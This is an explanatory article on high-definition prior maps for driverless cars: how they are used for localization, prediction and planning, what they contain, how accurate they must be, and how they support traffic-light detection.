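# High-definition maps for driverless cars: how much detail they need and whether they can cover all roads

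## What a prior map is and how a driverless car uses it

Many driverless cars carry a detailed map of the roads they drive on, which their software consults throughout the trip. Engineers call it a prior map because a company makes it before the trip, usually by sending sensor-equipped vehicles down each street. The most common kind is the high-definition map, or HD map, which records lanes, road edges, signals and traffic rules, with positions accurate to centimetres or decimetres. Phones and dashboards use a standard-definition map, or SD map, which shows roads, names and turns and is accurate to metres. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe in their survey *Maps for Autonomous Driving* that an SD map is generally enough for people, because they can see the other details of the road for themselves.

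A car can also infer the lanes from its sensors as it drives, without a prepared record of them. This is called online mapping.

### One junction, three maps

Take a crossroads with traffic lights. One approach has two lanes, the left for left turns only and the right for everything else.

The SD map shows an intersection as two lines that cross at a point. Each line has a street name, and the crossing may include a rule, such as a ban on a particular turn. The map doesn't show where the left-turn lane begins or how far the kerb is from the centre line. Monninger, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who developed the online mapping method *NavMapFusion* at Mercedes-Benz, consider this resolution too low for a car to use directly for driving.

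The HD map of the same place stores each lane as a strip with left and right edges and records which strip leads into which. The left-turn lane continues as a curved strip through the middle of the junction, where there are often no painted lines to follow. The map also gives the stop line, the outline of the pedestrian crossing, the position of each traffic light and the lane it controls, and which traffic has priority.

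In online mapping, a model uses camera images to draw a map of the lines around the car, and redraws it as the car moves. In Monninger and colleagues' set-up, the map covers a rectangle of 100 by 50 metres and shows lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. It does not show which traffic light applies to which lane. If a bus is standing at the near corner, the model has to infer the road behind it without seeing it. The approaches can also be combined, as in *NavMapFusion*, which uses an SD map as a rough guide and fills in the lanes from the cameras.

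### The car that carries the map

Driverless cars commonly combine three types of sensor. Lidar measures the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings by timing the return of laser pulses. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights. Radar measures how fast things are moving and works through rain, fog and dust. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, uses all three, as it explains in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*.

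The map matters more when the car, rather than a person, is responsible for the driving. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US road safety agency NHTSA, defines a Level 2 system as one that steers and controls speed while the human driver remains fully responsible. It defines a Level 4 system as one that is fully responsible for the driving within limited service areas and needs no human driver. If the map is wrong, an attentive Level 2 driver can correct the car, but a Level 4 car may have nobody on board who can.

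The limits within which such a system may drive are called its operational design domain. California's rules define this by area, road type, speed range, weather, time of day and other constraints. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed with the state in August, covers all road types, speed limits and hours of the day, in clear weather, rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road, and it limits the cars to an area drawn on a map.

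### Where the idea came from

In November 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles through a mock town on a disused air base in California. DARPA gave every team a road file with the geometry of the lanes, the lane markings, the stop signs and the parking lots, and an aerial photograph they could use to improve the file by hand. Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues (2008) describe in *Junior* how Stanford's car of that name, which finished second, used the file. Chris Urmson, then at Google, later wrote in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* that the race highlighted the value of digital maps, which let the vehicles anticipate where others would go, look in the right direction at junctions and save computing power.

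Google started its own project in 2009. The Next Web's *Google has self-driving cars… Self-driving cars!* (2010) reported that the cars had covered more than 140,000 miles by October 2010, with a trained person in the driving seat, and that they navigated with map data that manually driven vehicles had collected beforehand. Google also had people pick out the stop signs, lights and crosswalks, as John Leonard of MIT, who had led a rival team in the Urban Challenge, pointed out in Scientific American's *Hands-Off Training*.

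The name "high-definition map" came from a research group at Daimler in Germany. Late in 2010 the group decided to build a car that could drive itself from Mannheim to Pforzheim, the route of Bertha Benz's pioneering car journey of 1888. Ralf Herrtwich, who ran the group and later moved to the mapping company HERE, recalls that they wanted a map they could use almost as an additional sensor, and called it "high-definition" to distinguish it from navigation maps. The car completed the 103 km in August 2013, in six stages and with a safety driver. According to *Making Bertha Drive*, by Ziegler, Dang and colleagues, the map included whatever was fixed, necessary for driving and hard for sensors to detect reliably.

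### What the software does with the map

The first use is localization, working out the car's exact position and heading. Satellite positioning is too coarse for this. Junior's satellite and inertial unit was typically accurate to within a metre, but the road file also had errors, and during the race the two were often misaligned by a metre or more. To correct this, Junior used lasers to detect kerbs and to measure how strongly the road surface reflected, which revealed painted lines. The software then scored each possible sideways shift between the file and the road. A shift scored higher if it laid the reflective stripes on the file's lane markings, and lower if it put a detected kerb inside the lane. In one test run, the best match was about 80 cm from the satellite estimate, an error that would have put the wheels on the centre line.

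The Bertha car did the same with cameras and needed an accuracy of up to 20 cm. It matched visual landmarks in towns, and road markings and kerbs in the country, where the markings are often the only fixed features. In *Building maps for a self-driving car* (2016), Waymo reported that its cars could locate themselves to within 10 cm without relying on GPS. Every other use of the map depends on this one, because even a perfect record of the lanes doesn't help a car that has placed itself in the wrong lane.

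Once the car has located itself on the map, it can use the map to look up road beyond the reach of its sensors. The stereo camera on the Bertha car covered 60 metres, which a car travels in little more than two seconds at 100 km/h, the highest limit on the route. Obstructions shorten the view further. A truck can hide a stop line or a lane split, and *High-Definition Map Generation Technologies for Autonomous Driving* (Bao, Hossain and colleagues, 2022) lists such hidden objects among the things an HD map should contain. The map can't help the car detect a pedestrian behind the truck.

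Junior's route planner shows what a longer view is good for. For every place x in the road file it computed V(x), the expected cost, mostly in time, of getting from there to the next checkpoint:

V(x) = min over u of [ c(x, u) + Σ p(y | x, u) · V(y) ]

Here u is a possible action, such as changing lanes, c is its cost, and p is the chance that it takes the car to place y. A lane change might have a chance of success as low as 10%, because another vehicle may be in the way. A plan that left the change to the last moment therefore had a high cost, so Junior tended to change lanes early, before the turn was in sight.

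The car next uses the map to predict how other road users will move. The Bertha software assigned each detected vehicle to one or more mapped lanes, searched for every route the vehicle could reach within a short time, and projected a path along each. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes newer models that use the map for 50 to 100 metres around the vehicle, which makes their forecasts more accurate by narrowing them to plausible movements. In an example from Waymo (2020), the map records that a car approaching from a side street has a stop sign, so the software can react early if that car is coming too fast to stop. Waymo also maps which openings are real driveways, since many shops have shutters and dropped kerbs that look like them.

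The level of detail that prediction needs is less certain. *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues in which carefully prepared HD maps consistently beat both online maps and no map. *SD-RouteFusion* (2026) cites another study in which replacing the HD map with an SD map caused no significant loss. Both findings can be true, since a coarse map might supply most of the benefit. *SD-RouteFusion* also notes that one successful SD method learned from a "teacher" model that used HD maps, so it still depended on them for training.

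The fourth use is planning a legal path. The Bertha planner joined lane segments into a corridor to the destination and took its target speed from the speed limit in the map. To turn left out of a side road without priority, the car had to yield to traffic from the left and then merge with traffic from the right. The map stored each of these requirements as a relation between a stop line and the relevant lane, and the software kept the car at the line until its sensors could cover the whole junction. Some rules are local. In San Francisco, a car may not pass a bus stopped near a marked "safety zone" at more than 10 mph unless signs say otherwise, and Waymo added those zones to its map.

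The last step is to check the plan. The Bertha car did this during planning, because its planner could return only paths that stayed inside the corridor and clear of obstacles. Waymo has a separate system that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that fail. Waymo does not say in its description whether this system uses the map, though the system must get the speed limit from somewhere to check a path against the law.

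### Hard constraint or weighed input

A planner can treat the map as a hard constraint or as one factor to weigh against others. The Bertha planner minimized a score that penalized distance from the middle of the corridor, departure from the desired speed, and harsh acceleration or turning. It could trade these off against one another, but it also had to satisfy conditions of the form c(x(t)) ≤ 0. One of these conditions was staying within the mapped corridor, so the planner could not choose a path that crossed the corridor's edge, even if the tarmac beyond was clear.

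This makes a car predictable, but it can also leave the car stuck. On its first drive, the Bertha car twice stopped safely and needed its operator to continue, once where a construction site blocked the lane and once behind a double-parked delivery van. In the second case, the team had forbidden the car to go more than a metre into the opposite lane. When the road did not match the road file, Junior's software could switch to a mode named BAD_RNDF, after the file, and search for a drivable path without following the mapped lanes.

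The alternative is to treat the map as one more input and weigh it against the sensors. *Unified Map Prior Encoder for Mapping and Planning* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that assigns each line in the map a confidence U between 0 and 1. When the model combines the map with the camera view, it weights each line in proportion to U · exp(s), where s measures how relevant the line is to the spot in question. Lowering a line's confidence from 1 to 0.1 therefore cuts its weight to about a tenth, before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. On nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, adding HD, SD and satellite maps reduced the average error of the planned path from 0.72 to 0.42 metres and the collision rate from 0.22% to 0.12%. The HD lines came from the dataset's own map, so these results show how much a good map helps but provide little evidence about the effect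 of an outdated one.

Weighing the map against the sensors is hard because a disagreement between them can have several causes. The car should drop the map if the road has changed, but keep it if something is blocking the sensors' view. Monninger and colleagues add that the car may have misjudged its own position. Because prior maps are usually right, a model can learn to rely on them during training. *D2HDMap* (2026) reports large drops in performance when researchers took away the HD map a model had trained with, and suggests that such models may memorize the answer instead of learning to infer it. Peng (2025) writes in *Uni-PrevPredMap* that developers often assume an accurate and complete map, and that their methods may perform substantially worse without one.

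Waymo puts itself in the second camp. In its *10 AI Lessons* post, which Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) dates to 26 August 2026, the company says it treats its maps as "another input", alongside its sensors, that serves as "a mental memory". It says the maps are most useful in poor visibility and on complicated roads, and that they free the onboard computer to focus on what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Waymo was already comparing its maps to memory in 2020. It still uses HD maps, and says in the same post that they speed up validation, which lets it offer driverless rides from the first trip. The post does not explain how much weight the map gets when the cameras and lidar disagree with it. That question hardly arises for some map data, such as a speed limit with no sign in view, because the sensors have nothing to compare with the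 map.

A car that can overrule its map should be able to tolerate a less perfect one. The Bertha team marked about two thousand lane segments by hand, roughly twenty for every kilometre of a single route, and ended their paper by calling for cars that need less accurate and less frequently updated maps. This raises the questions of how much detail a driverless car needs in a map made before the trip, and whether anyone can produce that detail and keep it correct for every road.

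## What the map must hold, and how precisely

No common standard sets what an HD map must contain, and Chen and colleagues note that map providers often follow different specifications. Most commercial maps still have a similar structure, which Bao and colleagues describe as three layers. The road layer covers the road network, including its slopes, boundaries and directions of travel. The lane layer adds lane edges, widths, stopping areas and speed limits. The localization layer contains features the car can recognize to work out where it is, such as buildings, signs and surface markings.

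Whether a map entry is worth having depends partly on what the car would have to infer without it and what would happen if the entry were wrong.

### The road surface and the landmarks

A localization layer can be an image of the ground, a cloud of lidar points, or a list of landmarks such as poles and signs. Without it, the car would have to rely on satellite positioning, wheel sensors and any lane lines it could see. Lane lines are a good guide to the car's sideways position but help little in working out how far along the road it is, because they look much the same for hundreds of metres.

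An error in this layer gives the car a wrong position on the map. If the map places a sign half a metre too far back, a car that measures its distance from that sign will calculate its own position as half a metre too far back, and will stop half a metre past the stop line. Matching many features at once reduces the effect of any one bad entry.

Some maps also store ground height. *Argoverse* (2019), a public dataset of recorded drives with maps, gives it on a grid with one-metre cells. Software can use the heights to discard lidar returns from the road, which makes moving objects easier to pick out. Without stored heights, the software has to estimate the ground from the same lidar returns. If a stored height is too low, the road surface can look like an obstacle, and if it is too high, the software may discard a low object along with the road.

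### Lane edges, centrelines and the lane graph

If the map doesn't include lane edges, a car has to find them from painted lines, which many lanes lack. It can't safely assume a standard width either. In *Argoverse*, the Miami lanes suitable for route planning were 3.84 metres wide on average, with a spread of 0.89 metres. If the map misplaces an edge by 20 cm, every car that follows the map will drive off-centre there on every trip.

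A lane's centreline is useful for prediction because vehicles generally follow the middle of their lane. Software can compute the centreline from the lane's two edges, but it can't recover the edges from the centreline without knowing the width. The type of line marking also matters, because a car may plan to overtake across a double solid yellow line if the map records it as a broken one.

The lane graph records which lane leads into which. In *Argoverse*, each lane segment has a list of the segments before and after it, and several segments can overlap in the middle of a junction. Without the graph, the car would have to work out the connections from arrows, the layout of the far side of the junction and the movement of other traffic. A missing connection might only cause a detour, but a false one could send the car into an oncoming lane.

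A map can have every edge in the right place and still connect two lanes wrongly, so an accuracy figure in centimetres doesn't measure this kind of mistake. Such mistakes are easier to make where roads cross at different heights. Chen and colleagues explain that the usual square map tiles mix a flyover with the street below it, which is a problem for planning software that treats the road network as flat. They propose cutting the map into irregular patches in which no road passes over another.

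### Kerbs, crossings and rules

Lidar can detect a kerb at close range, but parked cars, leaves or snow may hide it. Waymo records kerb heights, which helps to distinguish a dropped kerb from one that would damage a wheel. If the map puts the kerb too far from the middle of the road, a car that trusts the map over its sensors could hit it. Some maps also mark everywhere a car can physically drive, including the shoulder, and the car can use this information in an emergency.

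Worn paint or a queue of traffic can hide a crosswalk. If the map doesn't include the crosswalk's outline, the car may approach too fast or wrongly predict that a person at the kerb will wait. Leaving a removed crosswalk in the map is much less dangerous, because it mostly makes the car slow down needlessly.

Stop lines are hard to see in time. A car at 50 km/h, braking gently at 2 metres per second squared, needs about 48 metres to stop, and from that distance a single van can hide the line. The car's nose may end up over the crosswalk if the mapped line is half a metre off, and the car may not stop at all if the line is missing from the map.

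The map needs to hold speed limits because a car cannot always read them from signs. The car may have joined the road after the last sign, and default limits often have no sign. Without the map, it would then have to guess the limit from the look of the street. However, a wrong limit in the map can make the car speed for kilometres with nothing in view to reveal the error.

For other signs and turn restrictions, the exact position of the sign usually matters less than which lanes it applies to and when. The *Map Data Model* of ad-map-access, an open-source library, attaches speed limits and other restrictions directly to individual lanes and requires an explicit record of which lane each traffic light applies to.

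### What four formats record

Lanelet2, an open-source map framework from researchers in Karlsruhe, builds on the lane strips of the Bertha map. It stores each lane as a pair of edge lines and keeps traffic rules as separate objects that refer to lanes, signs and stop lines. Software builds the lane graph from the edges and the rules for a given type of road user, so a bicycle and a car can get different graphs from one map. *Generation of Training Data from HD Maps in the Lanelet2 Framework* (2024) describes turning such maps into examples for machine learning.

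OpenDRIVE, a format from the standards body ASAM, describes road networks for driving simulators. It represents a road as a reference curve made of straight lines, arcs, spirals and polynomials, and places lanes beside the curve by their widths or borders. One sample entry is 95.89 metres long and has a curvature of −0.00049 per metre. Curvature is one divided by the radius, and a negative value means a right-hand bend, so this is a gentle right turn with a radius of about two kilometres. Version 1.7 covers only static content, which can include railway tracks and detailed surface files.

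The other two formats come from research datasets, mainly for predicting how road users will move. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset supplies a map with each recorded scene. According to *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), these maps include speed bumps and stop signs, and their lines consist of points half a metre apart. A later release included the entrances to driveways and car parks, according to Waymo's *Motion* page. *Argoverse 2* (2023), from the driverless car company Argo AI, stores lane edges in three dimensions, with the paint type of each.

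| | Lanelet2 | OpenDRIVE 1.7 | Waymo Open Motion | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane shape | Left and right edge lines | Reference curve with lane widths or borders | Centre lines and boundary lines | Left and right edges in 3D |
| Lane connections | Derived by software from the edges | Links between lanes, also through junctions | Lists of entry and exit lanes | Preceding and following segments |
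| Road edge | Lines marked as kerbs | Lane borders and heights | Road-edge lines | Outline of the driveable area |
| Speed limits | Rules attached to lanes | By road or by lane | By lane | None |
| Traffic lights | Rules that link lights to lanes | Signals and the lanes they apply to | Changing state and the lane controlled | None |
| Ground surface | Heights of mapped points | Elevation, banking, optional surface file | Heights of mapped points | Height grid with 30 cm cells, in one of its three datasets |

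The biggest differences between the formats come from their purposes. A simulator needs the banking of a bend, but a researcher predicting traffic can often do without it. None of the four is designed around a dense localization layer like the laser image of the road described below, although Lanelet2 and OpenDRIVE can store poles and signs. A driverless car therefore needs more than any of these files typically contains. The published datasets are also a weak guide to the maps in a company's own cars, because the company can leave out anything researchers don't need.

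### A test for inclusion

An item belongs in the lane or road layer if it changes slowly, the car can't count on seeing it in time, and a mistake about it is dangerous. The Bertha team had a similar rule for what to map.

*High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a scheme that sorts road information by how fast it changes. Vehicles and pedestrians move within seconds. An illegally parked car or a fallen tree may appear within minutes, and roadworks and lane closures change over hours. Lanes, signals, traffic rules and the shape of the road last for days or much longer, and only this last group suits a map made before the trip.

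Even lane geometry and crosswalks change. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) estimates how often they do so on city streets, using five months of records from Argo AI's cars. It divides each city into squares 30 metres across and counts only those the cars visited at least five times. About 7 in 1,000 squares changed in Pittsburgh and fewer than 1 in 1,000 in Palo Alto. A 10 km route crosses about 330 squares, so at the Pittsburgh rate about two would change in five months. At that rate a map is still useful, but the company that makes it has to keep updating it. Lambert and Hays would leave the car to detect cones, barriers and temporary lanes itself.

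The lane graph, stop lines and speed limits pass all three parts of the test. A parked car fails the first because it may soon move, however dangerous it is. Speed bumps are marginal because they change slowly and are hard to see at night, but missing one is more often uncomfortable than dangerous. Fire hydrants hardly affect a moving car, but they limit where a taxi can legally stop, which may be why Waymo's mapping team labels them. Kerbs are also marginal, since the car can usually sense them up close but has to plan its turn before it gets there.

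If a mistake about a stop line is dangerous, so is a wrong stop line in the map. The entries that most deserve a place under this test are therefore also the ones a car should check against its sensors whenever it has a clear view.

The localization layer needs a separate test because its landmarks, such as building fronts, may not affect how the car should drive. They have to be durable and easy to tell apart. Wijaya and colleagues cite a study of map qualities in which the similarity of the layout correlated most strongly with accurate localization, ahead of the positional accuracy of the mapped elements. This suggests that surveying the same landmarks more precisely is not always the best way to improve the layer.

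### Absolute and relative accuracy

Absolute accuracy is how close a mapped point is to its true position on the Earth. Relative accuracy is how closely the positions of mapped features relative to one another match reality. Suppose everything in a town's map is one metre too far east. A car that steered by a perfect satellite position would drive a metre off-centre. A car that located itself by comparing the map with its lidar would drive normally, because the kerbs, lanes and landmarks would all be shifted by the same amount.

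If the errors are independent, their standard deviations, which measure typical size, combine as follows:

σ_global² = σ_relative² + σ_map²

Here σ_relative is the car's position error relative to the map, σ_map is the map's error relative to the Earth, and σ_global is the car's error relative to the Earth. If σ_relative is 0.10 metres and σ_map is 0.50 metres, σ_global is 0.51 metres. The car's estimate of its latitude would be poor, but it could still stay in the middle of its lane.

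Absolute accuracy matters when a company joins maps from different suppliers, or when a car falls back on satellite positioning. Reid, Neish and Manning (2022), in *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that matching works badly on open or repetitive roads, such as rural highways, where there is little to match. Satellite positioning works best in those places and worst among tall buildings. A car that combines the two methods needs a map that agrees with both.

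The resolution of the file is separate from either kind of accuracy. *Argoverse 2* rounds the coordinates of its lane edges to one centimetre, but according to its documentation, the edges and ground heights can contain noise. The half-metre spacing of points in Waymo's dataset adds very little error, though it looks coarse. On a bend with a radius of 10 metres, a straight line between two such points strays from the true curve by only about 3 millimetres.

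### Matching lidar to a stored surface

Junior compared its laser readings with the lane markings in a road file, while other work at Stanford used a stored image of the road surface. Levinson, Montemerlo and Thrun (2007), in *Map-Based Precision Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments*, drove a car with lidar through city streets and mapped how strongly the ground reflected infrared light, in pixels 5 cm across. They kept only the flat road surface, which removed other vehicles from the image. On a later drive, the software tracked many guesses about the car's position and favoured those where the new lidar readings matched the image. This located the car to within about 10 cm, including in bad weather, in dense traffic and without GPS.

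Three years later, Levinson and Thrun's *Robust Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments Using Probabilistic Maps* made the method more tolerant of change. Each 15 by 15 cm cell of their map held the average brightness and how much it had varied. Brightness varied a lot in cells that cars often drove across, because the laser had sometimes hit a car and sometimes the road.

To find its place, the software gathered recent lidar readings into a grid of the same kind. Like Junior's software, it then scored possible shifts between the readings and the map, but in both directions (x, y) and within a few metres of the GPS position:

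P(x, y) ∝ prior(x, y) · ∏ [ exp( −(m − z)² / 2(σ_m + σ_z)² ) ]^α

The prior combines the GPS position with the previous estimate. For each cell, m and z are the brightness in the map and in the new readings, and σ_m and σ_z are their variations. The exponent α is below 1 to avoid overstating the certainty of the estimate, since neighbouring readings are not fully independent.

Suppose a cell has a brightness of 100 in the map and 60 in the new readings. If the combined variation is 10, the exponential is about 0.0003, which is strong evidence against that shift. If the variation is 40, it is about 0.6, and the mismatch is only weak evidence. The software also set a minimum variation so that a freshly repaved patch could not rule out the correct shift by itself. It averaged the best-scoring shifts because using only the best one could have made the steering oscillate.

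Levinson and Thrun mapped a large block in July and drove around it for ten minutes in dense traffic in September. The typical sideways error fell from 66 cm to 9 cm and the lengthwise error from 87 cm to 12 cm. They measured the remaining error by comparing the live estimate with a slower alignment of the recorded laser data to the same map. The 9 cm is therefore an error relative to the map, which matters for staying in a lane, and does not measure how accurately the map is positioned on the Earth.

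The map took up about 10 megabytes per mile. At that rate, the roughly four million miles of road in the United States would fit in 40 terabytes, so even then, storage was not the obstacle to mapping them all. Levinson and Thrun acknowledged that severe changes in weather or surroundings could make the method fail. Their car drove several hundred miles in city traffic without a localization failure, which was impressive for its time but far too short a distance to show that the method fails as rarely as driverless cars require.

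### How much error a lane allows

People in the industry usually expect an HD map to be accurate to within 10 to 20 cm. Wijaya and colleagues know of no official international document that sets this requirement. In *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Reid, Houts and colleagues at Ford tried to derive a figure from an acceptable failure rate and the room available in a lane.

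"Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles" starts from a target of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile, which is about the record of US commercial aviation and roughly a hundred times better than that of US roads. It assumes that one failure in a hundred causes a fatal crash, so it allows 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile. It assigns half of these to the vehicle's mechanical and electrical parts and half to the driving system. Localization gets a tenth of the driving system's half, or 10⁻⁹ failures per mile, because its errors carry over into planning and control. The paper rounds this to one failure in a hundred million hours.

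If errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about one in a hundred million lies more than 5.73 standard deviations from the average, so the allowed bound must be 5.73 times the standard deviation of the position error. This step simplifies by treating a failure rate per hour as a share of position estimates. Real errors may be large more often than a bell curve predicts, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution may not be normal.

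The room in the lane comes from geometry. A car with some uncertainty about its position occupies a box larger than itself, and the whole box has to fit inside the lane. For a lane of width w whose centre follows a bend of radius r, a box of length y can have a width of at most

x = √[ (r + w/2)² − (y/2)² ] + w/2 − r

The sideways limit is half the difference between the width of the lane and the width of the car. Reid and colleagues used the largest ordinary passenger vehicle, 2.1 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. In a straight 3.6-metre motorway lane, it has 0.75 metres to spare on each side. On a bend with a radius of 150 metres, allowing for 1.5 metres of lengthwise error, this margin falls to 0.72 metres. Bends matter much more in a 3.0-metre local lane, where a radius of 20 metres reduces the margin from 0.45 metres to 0.33.

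An error in heading uses up some of the limit, since a car at a slight angle takes up more width:

δ_lat + (δ_lon + δ_vert + l/2) · δθ ≤ sideways limit

The first three δ terms are the sideways, lengthwise and vertical errors, l is the length of the car, and δθ is the angular error in radians. On motorways, Reid and colleagues allowed an angular error of 1.5 degrees, which uses up about 15 cm of the error bound and leaves 0.57 metres. On local roads they allowed half a degree, which uses up about 4 cm and leaves 0.29 metres. Dividing the remaining bound by about 2.9 gives the accuracy the car must achieve 95% of the time.

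| Road | Vehicle | Sideways bound | Sideways accuracy, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Mid-size car | 0.72 m | 0.24 m |
| Motorway | Largest passenger vehicle | 0.57 m | 0.20 m |
| Local road | Mid-size car | 0.44 m | 0.15 m |
| Local road | Largest passenger vehicle | 0.29 m | 0.10 m |

On local roads the lengthwise requirement is the same as the sideways one, because a car partway through a right-angle turn needs both. On motorways the lengthwise requirement is much looser, at 1.40 metres. The vertical limit is based on a third of the standard 4.4-metre clearance between road decks, which is enough to determine which deck a car is on.

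These figures describe the car's error relative to the map. Reid, Neish and Manning later applied the local-road bound of 0.29 metres to the combined error of the map and the car's position. If the two errors have equal bounds, each bound is 0.29 divided by √2, or about 0.21 metres. Their 95% figure for each is 8 cm, even though they were considering driver assistance and accepted a hundred times as many failures per hour. They admit that an equal split seems unfair, since a company can take its time processing a map while a car must locate itself instantly, but they chose it so that ordinary cars in a fleet could also serve as mapping vehicles.

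Kusari and Saha (2023), in *Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles*, consider the 2019 framework far too restrictive. Human drivers leave their lane to pass small obstacles, and so do driverless cars. Drifting onto an empty motorway shoulder is also much less dangerous than drifting into the next lane. In place of a hard bound, they propose a penalty that grows with the distance x by which the car has crossed the lane edge:

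penalty = 1 − exp( −(x/λ)^k )

The values of k and λ depend on the speed limit and on which edge the car has crossed. With the suggested ranges, crossing an inner line by half a metre at 35 metres per second gives a penalty of about 0.5, while going the same distance onto the shoulder gives about 0.001. The penalty is then multiplied by a factor that rises as the gap in the next lane shrinks.

The idea is sensible, but the formula needs work. Its curvature factor, the actual radius divided by the minimum allowed radius, increases the penalty on gentler bends, even though Kusari and Saha accept that sharp bends need tighter limits. They did not test the scheme on a car, and it assumes a highly accurate lane map. Their argument weakens the case for one strict figure everywhere, but does not show that a driverless car can manage with a rough map.

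### Two lanes compared

A simpler calculation shows where the precision of the map matters most. It includes a source of error that the 2019 bound leaves out, namely how closely the car follows its intended path. Assume that the standard deviation is 0.10 metres for the map's lane edge, 0.10 for the car's position on the map, and 0.15 for control. If the three are independent, the total is

√(0.10² + 0.10² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.21 m

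A car 2.0 metres wide in a 3.6-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, or about 3.9 standard deviations. A car 2.1 metres wide in a 3.0-metre lane has 0.45 metres, or about 2.2 standard deviations. If errors are normally distributed, the first car would be over an edge about 0.01% of the time and the second about 3% of the time, almost three hundred times as often, although its lane is only a sixth narrower.

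Even a perfect map would raise the margin in the narrow lane only from 2.2 to 2.5 standard deviations. If the car also knew its position perfectly, control error would still limit the margin to 3.0. To reach the 5.73 standard deviations that Reid and colleagues ask for, the map, position and control errors would each have to fall to about 4.5 cm. They left out residential streets with 2.7-metre lanes as exceptions. On those streets, the larger car would have only 0.30 metres on each side, or about 1.5 standard deviations with the original errors.

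These percentages are not crash rates, because most crossings of a lane edge would be slight and a car with working sensors would detect a kerb or an approaching vehicle. But the calculation may understate the effect of map errors. Control errors last only seconds, whereas a misplaced edge stays in the map and affects every car that passes.

On a narrow street, a car can't safely hold its position using only a map, even a very good one. It has to measure its clearance from kerbs, parked cars and oncoming traffic as it goes. Many such streets also have no painted lanes. Argo AI's maps label a lane edge as "implicit" where there is no paint, and an accuracy of 10 cm means little for a line that exists only in the map. The map can still supply information that clearance measurements don't, such as whether the street is one-way, who has priority at the end of it and what the speed limit is.

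## Traffic lights: recording where they are and which lanes they govern

Traffic lights usually stay in place and govern the same lanes for years, so a company can record both their positions and their lanes in its map and leave the car to read only the colour. The car needs a camera for this because, as Fairfield and Urmson (2011) point out in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, a standard light shows its state only visually, so radar and lidar can't read it.

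The car has to establish whether a light exists, where it is in the camera image, whether it applies to the car's own lane and what colour it is. A mistake about whether the light exists is the most dangerous, because a detector that misses a red light gives the same output as it would on a road with no light, and nothing prompts the car to slow down. If the light is in the map, the mismatch between the map and the detector's output serves as a warning.

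A map also helps against false detections. Axios' *Self-driving cars would be nowhere without HD maps* describes a Tesla whose driver assistance system mistook a low moon for a yellow light and kept trying to slow down. Michael Ramsey, an analyst at Gartner, told Axios that an HD map would have shown the car that there were no traffic lights in the area.

### From a mapped point to a colour

The Urban Challenge had no traffic lights. Teams at Google and Stanford published methods for reading them in 2011, and both relied on a prior map. *Towards Fully Autonomous Driving* (Levinson, Askeland and colleagues, 2011) describes the Stanford method, which ran on Junior.

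Both methods need the position of each light in three dimensions. A single photograph gives the direction to a light but not its distance, so the usual solution is triangulation. Photographs from two places give two directions, and the light is where they cross.

Suppose a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels approaches a light that hangs 4 metres above it. From 60 metres away, the light appears 133 pixels above the horizon, and from 30 metres away, 267 pixels. The height in the image doubles over 30 metres, so the light is 60 metres from where the first measurement was taken. If the two measurements are each off by a pixel, in opposite directions, the calculated distance is off by about 0.7 metres and the height by 8 cm. The distance error matters little because later cars approach from the same direction. From 100 metres away, it shifts the light's expected position in the image by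 only about half a pixel.

Fairfield and Urmson automated this mapping and used it on more than 4,000 lights. Their map also recorded what each light controls.

On the road, the Stanford software began looking for a mapped light at a distance that depended on the camera's resolution and the car's braking distance. It used the car's position and heading to calculate where the light should appear in the image, then scored how closely each spot in a small region around that point matched a template of a traffic light. It multiplied these scores into a grid of probabilities carried over from earlier frames, and blurred the grid to allow for uncertainty. It took the cell with the highest value as the light's position and used the hue there to determine the light's colour.

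The last step was to apply the colour to the right lanes. In one example from Levinson and colleagues, the software tracked three lights at a junction and ignored the left-turn lights, which did not affect Junior's lane. Where several lights governed the lane, it treated each as a separate reading of the same signal. Suppose each reading is right 95% of the time, and red and green are equally likely beforehand. If two lights both read red, the odds of red are

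0.95² / 0.05² = 361 to 1

or about 99.7%. Real readings are less independent than this, since a low sun behind the junction can wash out every light at once.

With this method, Junior drove through junctions with traffic lights in real traffic for the first time. The car covered hundreds of miles in varied light and weather, always with a safety driver. That was a milestone in 2011, but again the distance was too short to prove the method reliable.

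The method also depends on good maps and precise localization, which were expensive. Barnes, Maddern and Posner (2015), in *Exploiting 3D Semantic Scene Priors for Online Traffic Light Interpretation*, note that the alternative, searching the whole image, increases the chance of false detections. They combined the two approaches, using prior 3D knowledge of the scene to guide an image detector.

### How much error the search can absorb

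An object of width s at distance d covers f · s / d pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. A sideways error in the car's position shifts the expected light by the same formula, with the error in place of s. A heading error θ shifts it by about f · tan θ, whatever the distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the results are:

| | Light 100 m away | Light 50 m away |
|---|---|---|
| Width of a 0.3 m lamp | 6 pixels | 12 pixels |
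| Shift from a 0.5 m position error | 10 pixels | 20 pixels |
| Shift from a 0.5° heading error | 17 pixels | 17 pixels |
| Shift from a 1° heading error | 35 pixels | 35 pixels |
| Gap between two lights 3 m apart | 60 pixels | 120 pixels |

At 100 metres, a half-metre position error and a half-degree heading error can together shift a traffic light about 27 pixels from its expected position in the image. A housing with three lamps is about a metre tall, or 20 pixels, so a search window 75 pixels square would allow for both errors. That window covers about 0.2% of a 2,048 by 1,550 pixel image, which leaves few other things for the software to mistake for a light.

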